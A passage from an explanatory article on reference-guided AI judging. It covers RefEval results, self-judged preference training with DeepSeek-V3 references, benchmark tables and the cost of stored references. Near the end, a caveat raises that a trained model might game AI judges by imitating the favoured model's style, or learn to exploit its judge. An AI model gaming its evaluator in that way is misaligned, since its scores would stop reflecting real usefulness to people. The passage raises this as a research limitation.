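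Shi and colleagues' judges, by contrast, were 3.5 points more accurate at choosing between summaries with RefEval and GPT-4o's reference than without a reference. The difference may come from the task. A judge comparing two summaries penalizes either one for an unfamiliar fact, and the penalties can cancel out. A judge that checks one sentence at a time has no second summary to offset the penalty. The reference may also have helped because the summaries had to follow detailed instructions, and a reference can show what those require.

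RefEval still carries some of this risk, because it tells the judge to discourage material that goes beyond the reference.

### Using the references in training

Shi and colleagues also tested whether reference-guided judging could help train a model. They compared it with the more obvious use of a stronger model's answers, training the weaker model to imitate them.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote answers to 60,000 varied instructions. Two models, Llama 3 8B and a version of Qwen2.5 7B, first learned to imitate those answers. Each model then wrote five new responses to every instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, with DeepSeek-V3's answer as the reference. The best and worst responses became a training pair for direct preference optimisation. Separate runs repeated this second stage, some without references and others with scores from ArmoRM, an existing reward model.

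The results are scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares each model's responses with GPT-4's:

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
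| Imitation, then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Imitation, then ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Self-judging with references beat imitation alone by 16 to 21 points. Most of that improvement came from self-judging itself, which added 12 to 16 points without references. The references added another 2 to 6, enough to match or slightly beat the reward model.

The benefit was largest on coding and maths, where a reference is most likely to settle which response is right. It also depended on which model wrote the references. GPT-4o-mini's references for Llama added only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

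The scores come from AI judges, which rate DeepSeek-V3's own answers very highly. A model that learns to sound more like DeepSeek-V3 might therefore score better without being more useful to people. The experiment also used only one round of preference training, so it doesn't test whether a model would eventually learn to exploit its reference-guided judge.

### What the stored references save

Generating 60,000 references with DeepSeek-V3 cost about $40. The references were used in 600,000 pairwise judgments, so using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge would have taken ten calls per instruction instead of one.

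In the earlier example of 20 models answering 500 questions, suppose each question takes 200 tokens, each candidate answer or reference takes 800, and each judge output takes 500. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gives list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, and $0.30 and $2.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Writing references | Judging 10,000 answers | Total |
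|---|---|---|---|
| Opus judges directly | None | $175 | $175 |
| Opus writes references, Flash judges | $10.50 | $17.90 | $28.40 |
| Flash judges without references | None | $15.50 | $15.50 |

The references cut the cost of using the stronger model by about 84%. At these prices, they save money when each question has at least two candidate answers. With only one, grading with references would cost more than having Opus judge directly, because Opus would have to write a full solution for every verdict.

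Checking the references costs more than generating them, but the developer can reuse that work too. If checking them all is too expensive, the developer could start with questions on which several strong models disagree, although this would miss any mistake the models all share.
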